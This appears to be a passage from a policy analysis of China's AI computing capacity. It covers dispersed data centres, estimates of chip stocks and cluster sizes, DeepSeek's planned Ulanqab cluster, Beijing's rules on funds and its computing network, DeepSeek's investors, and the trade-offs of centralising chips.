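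In December 2025 China also opened a network for this purpose, the Future Network Test Facility, which connects 40 cities through 55,000 kilometres of fibre. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, the linked sites reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The calculation for Ulanqab's fibre suggests that this is plausible for well-matched sites with enough reserved capacity, but it does not show that the network could do the same for dozens of centres with different chips, all sending data at once.

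### Work that tolerates distance

A developer needs computing power for much more than the main training run. Once a model is finished, any site can hold a copy and serve users without exchanging data with other sites. A site can also use its copy to generate examples for training the next model, sending only the text.

Much of reinforcement learning can also be split among distant sites. In this stage the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computation usually goes into the attempts, which different sites can make independently. The sites send back little data, since an attempt of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of text. They also need regular copies of the updated model. At one byte per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take about nine minutes to send over a line of ten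 gigabits per second. The sites can keep working in the meantime because attempts by a slightly outdated copy are still useful.

Prime Intellect showed in May 2025 that reinforcement learning can run on dispersed machines, when it used computers around the world to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training. If most of the reinforcement learning for a frontier model like this could take place elsewhere, the central cluster would need little more than half the chips that a single-site run would.

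Small centres could therefore contribute to frontier models. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter fits in the memory of nine H100s, so even a centre as small as the one in Lichuan, with the computing power of about 150 H100s, could hold several copies. But someone would have to adapt the model to each centre's chips and keep the software working. This might be worthwhile for a centre with 5,000 similar chips, but hardly for one with 200 chips of two kinds. Developers are more likely to use small centres to serve nearby customers, which at least leaves better chips free for training.

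### When dividing the chips pays

Dispersion also has a benefit, because more teams can try different methods. The following illustration compares the two effects. Suppose a country has a fixed stock of chips and ten teams, and that the result of a training run depends on

effective compute = computing power × efficiency

where efficiency is how much a team gets out of each operation. With natural logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition, so gains and losses are easy to compare. A team with a tenth of the chips loses ln 10 = 2.30.

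Now suppose that the logarithm of the teams' efficiency follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of ten teams is then 1.54σ above the average. If the chips stay divided, the best team does better than an average team with the whole stock only if

1.54σ > 2.30, or σ > 1.50

If σ is 1.50, a team one standard deviation above average gets about 4.5 times as much out of each chip as a typical team. Differences that large are probably rare between experienced teams.

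The result is very different if the chips can move to the winning team. Suppose the ten teams use a fifth of the stock for trials, and the winner then gets the rest. The trials reduce the winner's computing power by only ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 in log terms, so the competition does better than giving an average team all the chips if σ is above 0.145, a difference in efficiency of about 16 per cent. The table shows the typical result of each arrangement, where 1 is the result of an average team with all the chips.

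| σ | Advantage of a team one standard deviation above average | Chips stay divided | Winner gets the chips after trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 times | 0.47 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The trials help only if they predict which team will do best at full scale. Each team has 2 per cent of the stock for its trial, and the winner's run is 40 times larger. Methods that work well in small runs sometimes fail in large ones. If the correlation between a team's trial result and its efficiency at full scale is 0.5, the gain halves and σ must exceed 0.29, a difference of about 34 per cent. That is still far below the threshold for a permanent division.

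Two of the assumptions favour concentration. The first is that teams do not learn from one another during the trials, whereas Chinese developers publish a great deal and copy good ideas within months. The second is that, without competition, a ministry would choose a team of average ability. It might instead choose a below-average team with good political connections, though a ministry that could recognise a good team in advance would gain less from trials.

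Local competition can help or harm frontier training, depending largely on whether stronger teams can take over the chips of those that fall behind. Stronger teams can easily take over rented clusters, but a local state company can hold on to its chips if the government covers its losses.

### How many chips China has

In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by every route. It measured them in H100 equivalents, which compare chips only by maximum speed, not by memory or software.

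| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic share. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's models need, gives nearly the same total. The estimate for chips inside China, about 1.8 million, falls between the official capacity figures for December 2025 and June 2026, which equal about 1.6 million and 2.2 million H100s at sixteen-bit precision. This agreement supports the estimate somewhat, although nobody knows how many smuggled chips the official figures include. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate for smuggling,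 660,000 by the end of 2025.

More than a third of the total was abroad. A delay between a company and its cluster matters little for training as long as the chips are close to one another, although ChinaTalk doubted that companies could use the chips abroad for large training runs because of the delay between China and the data centres. Chinese practitioners told Asia Society in July that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which they used through partners abroad. The American rule of November 2026 therefore threatens the part of the supply that Chinese developers value most for training.

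Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The difference is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

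Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. Each chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and Chinese factories make few of them. Better coordination between Chinese cities would not fix this shortage. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

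### The largest clusters in China and the United States

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei has not published its size, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour showed which buildings were running. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the company had probably installed. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 chips with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s, although the true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000.

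| Site | Main owner or operator | H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,100,000 | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 820,000 | June 2026 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 280,000 | April 2026 |
| Bayin, Ulanqab | VNET | 123,000 | October 2026 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | November 2026 |

VNET, a Chinese data centre operator, runs the Ulanqab site, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that ByteDance may own and use the chips. The only other Chinese site that Cottier and Bye found likely to match Horinger was Huawei's data centre in Wuhu. An Epoch AI table from June put Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at 130,000, but the later search did not confirm this. By all these estimates, China's largest cluster is roughly a tenth the size of America's. The largest American site passed 100,000 H100s in September 2024,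 so China is about two years behind on this measure.

The Malaysian site is larger than any of the Chinese ones. Epoch AI does not name its users, but the site is in Johor, where ByteDance and Oracle have a cluster. That cluster accounts for most of the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of chips rented abroad.

All of Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power in May 2026, about 17 per cent of China's total. Trivium China (2026) compares this to Colossus 1, a single campus in Memphis that SpaceX's AI business had already surpassed with Colossus 2. Projects in operation accounted for only 7.46 per cent of the region's planned investment.

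China's largest clusters are nevertheless much bigger than its leading models of 2025 needed. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, Horinger's chips could complete 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is about half the number used to train Grok 4, nearly four times the number for GPT-5 and 17 times the number for Qwen3-Max. Even at 20 per cent, Horinger could train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in less than two months.

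Such a calculation assumes that one developer has the whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a data centre can divide its chips among many jobs and users, and Huawei probably serves a wide range of customers at Horinger. Huawei's chips are another obstacle, since the practitioners who spoke to Asia Society placed them about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Large runs on Chinese chips are still possible. Meituan, a food delivery company, reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

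### DeepSeek's planned data centre in Ulanqab

Ulanqab was best known for potatoes before it began trying to attract data centres. The city worked with Huawei on its first cloud data centre in 2013 and set up a Big Data Administration in 2017. That year it also started laying two direct cables to Beijing, although its industrial park had very few companies to use them. Alibaba began building there in 2018. The general manager of Alibaba Cloud's data centre business cited the cable as a major advantage, along with the 100-minute train journey from Beijing.

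What the local government built was useful to any large customer, though it could easily have wasted its money. More than a dozen companies now have projects in the city, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Envision, a green technology company, opened a campus there in August 2026. The campus has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and could eventually hold a million chips, but it has not yet reached either figure.

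TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to build a data centre of about 1 gigawatt in Ulanqab and install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The first part could open in late 2027 or early 2028. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the size of the order is undisclosed and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, so both the number of chips and the opening date could change.

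The chips would form a large cluster by Chinese standards. Projections in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) imply that a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 would equal nearly 80,000 H100s, about the computing power Horinger has now. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* reports that Huawei aims to ship 750,000 chips in the 950 series in 2026, and 160,000 would be about a fifth of those. One developer would therefore have a substantial share of China's best domestic chips, in a city that had competed to host them.

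The full project would need far more money. VNET's campus in the same city costs about $38 million for each megawatt of computing equipment, by Epoch AI's estimates, so a gigawatt would cost about $38 billion. DeepSeek's current funding round, mainly for computing power, is worth up to $15 billion. Cheap land and a good cable are small items in a budget of this size, but they can determine which of several cold and windy cities gets the project.

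DeepSeek currently plans to use the Huawei chips to answer users, not to train models, so the cluster would help its training mainly by freeing other chips. The company could train on the Huawei chips if it loses access to better ones abroad. It would then have a large set of identical chips in one place, which it could not have assembled from the surplus of a hundred small centres.

DeepSeek would probably have built a similar data centre in another northern city if it hadn't chosen Ulanqab, so China as a whole gained less than Ulanqab did. DeepSeek, Alibaba and whoever uses VNET's campus are also competitors, so having their data centres in one city doesn't put the chips under one developer's control. But if two of them ever wanted to train a model together, they could link their sites with a few kilometres of fibre instead of a few thousand. In this case, competition between local governments,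 helped by Beijing's decision to make Inner Mongolia a national computing hub, has brought several large clusters to the same place.

### How much of the gap is due to dispersion

The United States and China have put similar shares of their AI chips in their largest sites. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China (72 per cent of the world total against 10), and its largest cluster is about nine times the size of China's largest. If China dispersed its chips much more than the United States does, the gap between their largest clusters would be far wider than the gap in total computing power.

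The division among companies looks similar too. According to *Why America Wins*, an analysis by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent. OpenAI therefore has five to ten times as much as DeepSeek, which is again close to the ratio between the two countries' totals. These shares are rough and will have changed, but they do not suggest that China's computing power is unusually fragmented.

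Somewhere between 7.5 and 25 per cent of China's computing power sits idle in local government projects. The effect of local rivalry can be estimated separately from this share. The table shows how China's largest cluster would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | China's largest cluster (H100 equivalents) | Size of Colossus 2 relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation in autumn 2026 | 123,000 | 9 times |
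| All users share the idle local chips in proportion to what they have | 133,000–164,000 | 7–8 times |
| The largest cluster gets half of the idle local chips | 205,000–400,000 | 3–5 times |
| China has as many chips as the United States and divides them as it does now | 890,000 | 1.2 times |

The scarcity of chips clearly matters most. If the chips in idle local centres had gone to other buyers in the usual proportions, the American lead would hardly have changed. They would have made a large difference only if one developer had received most of them, and neither private competition nor local government decisions would have led to that. The estimate in the third row is also optimistic, because many of the idle chips are old or slow, and some manufacturers would never have made them without orders from local governments.

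Losing access to foreign data centres could do more damage than leaving local ones idle. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, while idle local capacity is equivalent to between 165,000 and 550,000, and most of it is harder to use.

China's total computing capacity in June 2026 equalled about 2.2 million H100s, twice that of the American site Colossus 2. But combining it all in one cluster would require taking the chips from every company that uses them, including those that serve hundreds of millions of people, and making dozens of incompatible types work together. American companies could also combine their clusters, and they have many more of them.

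The gap in cluster size, about two years, is also much longer than the gap of about four to eight months between the countries' best models. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with more efficient methods, distillation and chips abroad. A larger domestic cluster would help them, but they have not yet come close to using the full capacity of their largest existing clusters to train a single model. For now, a leading developer probably needs better chips, and more of them for experiments, at least as much as it needs a larger site.

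That may soon change. Epoch AI has projected that by about the end of 2027 the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, more than all the computing power inside China in the summer of 2026. It expects a single American site to reach the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s by November 2027.

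## How Beijing tries to concentrate resources

To match training runs of that size, a Chinese developer would need more chips than any company or city in the country has. Only the central government could order other companies and cities to hand over their chips, and it has shown little sign of wanting to. Instead, it warns local governments against duplication, limits how they may invest, lists the country's computing centres in a single database and buys shares in leading developers.

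### Warnings and encouragement

In March 2024 Xi Jinping told local governments to choose emerging industries that suited their own conditions and to avoid "industry bubbles". In July 2025, at a meeting on urban development, he complained that new projects were "always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". He asked whether every province should be developing them. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, printed the remarks on its front page, although state media usually publish only Xi's more formal comments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*.

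Xi had to repeat the advice, which suggests that it had little effect the first time. In energy storage, 26 of the 31 provinces had published targets for new capacity by 2025, and together these came to more than double the national target.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning body, followed with its own warning in August 2025. Fortune reported that Zhang Kailin, a commission official, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI and to encourage provinces to complement one another. Zhang did not say which part of the industry had too much investment or which provinces should hold back. At the same briefing, the commission promised to help private companies produce more "dark horses", probably meaning unexpected successes like DeepSeek.

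In March 2026 Xi urged Jiangsu to lead the country in "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth driven by new technology. Two days later, according to Reuters, the province's governor said Jiangsu had more than 1,500 AI companies, the second-largest computing capacity in China and 66 registered large models. The mayor of Yangzhou, a city in Jiangsu, announced computing subsidies and programmes to attract AI specialists.

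Xi's messages are compatible if he means that strong provinces should develop AI and weak ones should stay out. Jiangsu has China's second-largest provincial economy, so it is a sensible place to develop AI. But Beijing has not publicly told any province to stay out. An official in a poor province can agree that China has too many data centres and still think the surplus is elsewhere. An official who cancels a project also loses the credit for it, while the whole country shares the benefit of less duplication.

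Despite the warnings, Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, according to Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, and the town of Shatian presented its plan for a computing park that July. Guangzhou has at least chosen a speciality, since it wants to become a centre for models that serve particular industries. The warnings may have stopped other projects that never became public.

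### Rules for markets, funds and data centres

Beijing also has binding rules, including those for a unified national market. Since August 2024, a State Council regulation has required governments to conduct a fair competition review before they issue any measure that affects business. Without a basis in law or the State Council's approval, they may not subsidize particular firms or force firms from elsewhere to invest locally.

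Cities have ways around the regulation. It allows exceptions for measures that promote scientific and technological progress, if no alternative would harm competition less and the measure has an end date. A city can plausibly claim this exception for an AI subsidy. The reviewers are also not very independent. When a city government issues a measure in its own name, the city's market regulator reviews it with the department that drafted it.

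The rules on government guidance funds are more specific. Yang (2025) reported in a Chinese securities newspaper that China had more than 2,000 government investment funds in mid-2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan. He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, told Yang that the funds' investments overlapped heavily and even harmed the unified market. Local governments had also used such funds to poach companies and specialists from their neighbours, according to the introduction to CSET's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), an English translation of the first of the three sets of rules.

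| Published | Issued by | Main orders to local governments |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | State Council's General Office | Do not create funds just to attract companies, and avoid competing with similar funds |
| January 2026 | Planning commission | List each province's priority industries, and merge or wind up overlapping funds |
| June 2026 | State Council's General Office | Create no new funds at county level, with few exceptions |

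The 2025 guidance encouraged funds to lower or drop the share of money that companies must reinvest locally. But these requirements were still popular with local officials in August 2026, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees. Such requirements can pull a developer's spending towards several cities at once, as Zhipu's local subsidiaries suggest.

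Under the 2026 rules, funds should not follow others blindly into fashionable industries, but the provinces choose which industries to support. The planning commission's trial measures have each provincial government approve its own list of priority industries and file it with the commission, so all 31 provinces could list AI. The order to merge or wind up overlapping funds applies to funds in the same area, so two AI funds in one city may have to combine. Funds in neighbouring provinces can go on bidding for the same company. In the same month, the commission issued rules for evaluating how funds choose their investments, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026). Evaluations could discourage copying if officials' careers came to depend on them.

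The restriction on counties is the clearest of these orders, because Beijing can easily check whether a county has created a fund. Counties have less money than cities and provinces, so the restriction should remove many of the smallest bidders without much affecting the largest. Under the June document, governments are also told to merge similar or inefficient funds, according to the Chinese rating agency Dagong (2026).

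The planning commission tightened its approval requirements for data centres in 2025. Reuters reported that July that the new conditions applied to projects planned after 20 March. They included a minimum utilisation rate and an agreement to buy power, and local governments could no longer take part in small computing projects. The minimum rate directly addresses idle centres, but its effect depends on how officials measure utilisation, since a measure based on racks would include servers that nobody rents.

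The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, works against concentrating resources. It mentions AI more than 50 times and includes a detailed programme for using it throughout the economy and society. Local officials will find AI among Beijing's priorities in almost any chapter. The programme is mainly about using AI, which every province can do, and much less about training frontier models, which only a few can.

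### The campaign against price wars

Beijing's campaign against involution covers AI as well as cars and solar panels. The party magazine Qiushi criticised illegal subsidies, "blind" investment and barriers to outside companies in July 2025, and the party's top economic body promised to regulate how local governments attract investment. Officials have since encouraged companies to promise restraint, drafted changes to the Pricing Law to ban sales below cost and arranged a few mergers in various industries. Wang found that the campaign had produced no meaningful results so far.

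China had at least 130 large language models by the middle of 2023, and a price war among their developers then cut the price of using one by more than 90 per cent. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the competition "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Baidu would have gained from having fewer competitors, but his complaint has some merit. At a tenth of the old price, a developer must process ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and that requires chips. Models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Some of the chips used for this could have trained better models instead.

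Many companies leave the market without intervention from Beijing. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in the two years before August 2026. Few of them can have been training large models, since only about 140 companies registered to do so in 2024. Their closures therefore freed mainly office space and programmers rather than chips.

Wang cites observers who doubt that Beijing will enforce the campaign strictly, because low prices spread AI through the economy and push Chinese companies to sell abroad. Their doubt is reasonable. Surplus capacity loses money for the investors who paid for it, but a government that wants factories and hospitals to use AI may see it as a cheap way to achieve that. Beijing may also want a frontier model, though, and the surplus chips would be more useful for that if they were in one place.

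### A national network of computing centres

Beijing is also trying to make chips easier to share without moving them. In April 2026 the leadership made computing power one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that China had built more than 70 data links between major computing hubs and other regions by September and approved 17 regional nodes to connect computing centres. A telecommunications plan from the same month would connect mobile, fibre and satellite networks to the country's computing power, according to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026).

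China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described the network's three stages at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the first stage, operators enter their computing resources in a single, constantly updated database. Gao said about 70 per cent of this work was complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to assign computing tasks, at first only within companies or between firms that already cooperate. The third stage, in which tasks move freely between providers, could take one or two decades.

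In late 2026, the network was mainly a list of computing resources and a set of cables linking some of the sites. The list helps small customers find spare chips, but it cannot turn scattered chips into a large cluster. Frontier developers have less need of it because China has only a few dozen large clusters, and developers can ask the owners directly.

No leading developer has publicly said it used the network for a frontier training run, and Gao's timetable gives little reason to expect one soon. The network could help indirectly by moving small jobs out of large clusters. If small tenants occupy 3,000 chips in a cluster of 10,000 and the network finds them equally good chips elsewhere, a large developer can rent the whole cluster. But the small tenants would have to agree, and a company whose software runs on Nvidia chips will not want to move to a centre with domestic ones.

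The planning commission does not intend to force anyone to share computing power. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said in June 2026 that market forces would play a decisive role in the national network, while the commission would provide coordination and guidance (China Daily, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). A local state company can therefore register its chips, refuse every offer for them and still count as part of the network.

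### Money from the centre

The industry and finance ministries set up the 60 billion yuan national AI fund in January 2025 (Ma and Tan, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, 2025). The fund is small by the standards of Chinese industrial policy, equal to about 1.3 per cent of what all government investment funds managed in mid-2024. Its two founding contributors were the third phase of the national chip fund, or Big Fund, and a Shanghai investment company (Global Times, *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations*, 2025).

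Neither contributor is a province, so the matching money that American Affairs says provinces must provide would have to come later, when the fund backs a particular project or a local fund. The planning commission's measures encourage national funds to set up joint frontier-technology funds with local governments. Joint funds give Beijing some influence over local spending, but they can also make poor projects attractive to provinces. Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion yuan and brings its province 7 billion in benefits. The province would lose 3 billion by paying for it alone. If a national fund pays half, the province gains 2 billion, but the country still loses 3 billion unless other provinces benefit too.

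Matching helps concentrate resources in one way, because the provinces that can most easily raise their half are the rich ones, where most leading developers already work. But officials in those provinces will also want something in return for their money, which brings back the local conditions on funding that Beijing has tried to discourage.

The planning commission announced a second central fund in March 2025, hoping to attract about a trillion yuan from local governments and private investors, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The fund has 100 billion yuan and invests in several technologies besides AI. It puts money into three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, which in turn finance smaller funds that private firms usually run. Each regional fund serves several cities, so it has less reason than a city's own fund to favour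 one of them. Wang found, however, that investors at each level of such chains add conditions. Government funds nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials usually change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, and private managers want to sell within about the same three to five years. A developer may therefore receive money that Beijing meant for long-term research but be expected to earn revenue quickly.

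### Who invested in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 are the best evidence of how Beijing picks companies to support, because it had taken no outside money before. Early reports gave the state the leading role. On 6 May the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the first round at a valuation of about $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that DeepSeek was in talks with the national AI fund, whose main backer is the Big Fund. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* called the Big Fund's role the clearest sign yet that Beijing had chosen DeepSeek as one of its central bets.

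Two days later The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, planned to invest more than anyone else, and he did. The table shows the main investors in the first round, which closed in June, and in the second, which China Daily described as nearly complete in October. The June amounts come from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). The second-round amounts are calculated from a reported total of 105.5 billion yuan and the investors' shares, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) took from company registration records.

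| Investor | June round (billion yuan) | October round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Not reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10.1 |
| CATL and its funds | 5 | 10.1 |
| Monolith, a private investment firm | 3 | 7.6 |
| NetEase, JD.com and IDG | 3 each | NetEase and IDG invested again, amounts not reported |
| Two smaller investment firms | 1.5 each | Invested again, amounts not reported |
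| China Mobile | Not named | 8.1 |
| Entity under Citic Securities | Not named | 8.1 |
| National AI fund | Invested, amount not reported | Not named |

The June amounts add up to 50 billion yuan without the national AI fund, which matches the total of about 50 billion that Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites from a stock exchange filing. Fortune (2026) confirmed in July that the fund took part, but its investment was probably small. Since the published figures are rounded, it may have put in a few billion yuan. At a valuation of 350 billion, 3 billion would have bought less than 1 per cent of the company.

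The state got more rights than the size of its investment would suggest. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the other investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the national AI fund bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights, but it could not outvote Liang, who controlled about 84 per cent of DeepSeek before the round. The fund's vote probably matters less than its access to the company. Beijing can also influence a Chinese developer through regulators, even if it owns no shares.

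State companies played a larger part in the second round. China Mobile, which belongs to the central government, and the Citic entity together supplied about 15 per cent of the money, and China Telecom also invested. Citic Securities is a state-controlled broker, so some of its contribution may have come from clients. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Even so, Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, and the published names do not include the national AI fund.

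Beijing was supporting a company that had already succeeded in competition. DeepSeek had released V3, R1 and V4 by the time the national AI fund invested, and private companies were eager to buy shares. The fund's stated purpose was to finance early-stage ventures, but DeepSeek was already worth 350 billion yuan. The two rounds raised about 155 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the fund's entire capital, so other investors would have concentrated a great deal of money in DeepSeek without the fund.

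Moonshot also has both state and private investors. A state fund in Beijing, another in Shanghai and China Mobile had all become shareholders by May 2026, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). But Alibaba and Tencent had invested earlier, and the venture arm of Meituan, a private company, led the latest round. Cheng describes the state investors as consolidating around a small group of AI champions. China Mobile owns stakes in both DeepSeek and Moonshot and has no obvious reason to want either to fail, which suggests that this group will keep competing.

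Beijing has also limited where leading developers can get money. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 the planning commission quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government permission. This makes them more dependent on Chinese investors, including local governments. A rule meant to increase central control could therefore give cities more influence over developers that cannot raise enough from private companies at home.

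### Chips stay with their owners

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which Beijing took AI chips from one city or company and gave them to another. It has mostly intervened in what companies may buy. For example, the national internet regulator banned Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to Maginative's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*. The ban showed that Beijing can control purchases by even the largest companies. But banning a purchase does not send the chip to another Chinese developer, so the ban changed which chips China has without concentrating them.

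Moving installed chips would be difficult. The owner may owe money to a bank that is counting on rental income from the chips, and a city that lost its data centre would want compensation. Engineers would have to reconnect the chips in a building with enough power and cooling. Private companies would also invest less if they expected to lose their best equipment whenever a competitor released a better model. Under the theory of market-preserving federalism, a government that wants investment must calm such fears.

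Beijing could more easily influence who receives new chips. So far DeepSeek's planned order from Huawei looks like an ordinary purchase, with no sign that the government assigned the chips. If Beijing started to set priorities, other developers would wait longer, but nobody would have to dismantle a working data centre. State investors could be another route. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that these investors increasingly provide access to computing power as well as capital. China Mobile has large data centres and could offer DeepSeek or Moonshot a whole cluster.

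### What central control could lose

The main argument against giving Beijing more control is that its leaders did not foresee which kind of AI would matter most. When they adopted a national AI plan in 2017, they thought of AI mainly as computer vision, speech recognition and industrial automation, according to a history by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii soon led the world in facial recognition. If Beijing had concentrated the country's chips in 2020, many of them would probably have gone to those companies. The release of ChatGPT then showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind in a field that policymakers had not yet recognised as important. Even DeepSeek's success in 2025 seems to have surprised the leadership.

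Central control can also serve purposes other than capability. Carnegie found that Beijing tends to encourage AI companies when it feels technologically weak and to restrain them when it feels strong. In 2021, during a period of confidence, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Alibaba has since become one of China's leading model developers. If the government had also controlled Alibaba's chip supply, the company might have received few chips when it needed them to start training large models. The finding that centralisation made industrial policy less suitable for local conditions also suggests that central control may not send resources where they are most useful.

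Beijing now has less need to guess which teams to back, because competition has shown which ones can train strong models. The government could give those teams priority for large clusters while leaving everyone else free to experiment on smaller ones. Most of the variety in Chinese AI came from private companies, so merging DeepSeek with Moonshot would end many more experiments with new kinds of models than closing an idle data centre in a remote city. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits competition between local governments, along with state funds that spread investment inland, with helping China's internet boom of the mid-2010s. But internet start-ups did not have to share a fixed supply of advanced chips, so the boom is weak evidence for spreading computing power the same way.

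The case for allocating chips by past results is convincing as long as better models come mainly from training on more chips with methods that today's leaders already understand. If the next advance comes from an unknown team with a different method, a priority list drawn up this way will leave that team short of chips. To prevent this, Beijing would need to reserve some good clusters for newcomers and revise the list often, and companies already on the list would lobby against both measures.

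Simple central rules can stop good local projects as well as bad ones. A company owned by the city of Kunshan helped finance one of Zhipu's early investors. Kunshan ranks as a county, so under the June 2026 rules it could not normally create a new fund to do something similar. A minimum utilisation rate might have blocked Ulanqab's early investment in cables to Beijing, because officials there could not have shown that Alibaba would come. A rule requiring a signed contract with a large customer would have let the later data centres go ahead, but somebody still had to pay for the cables before then.
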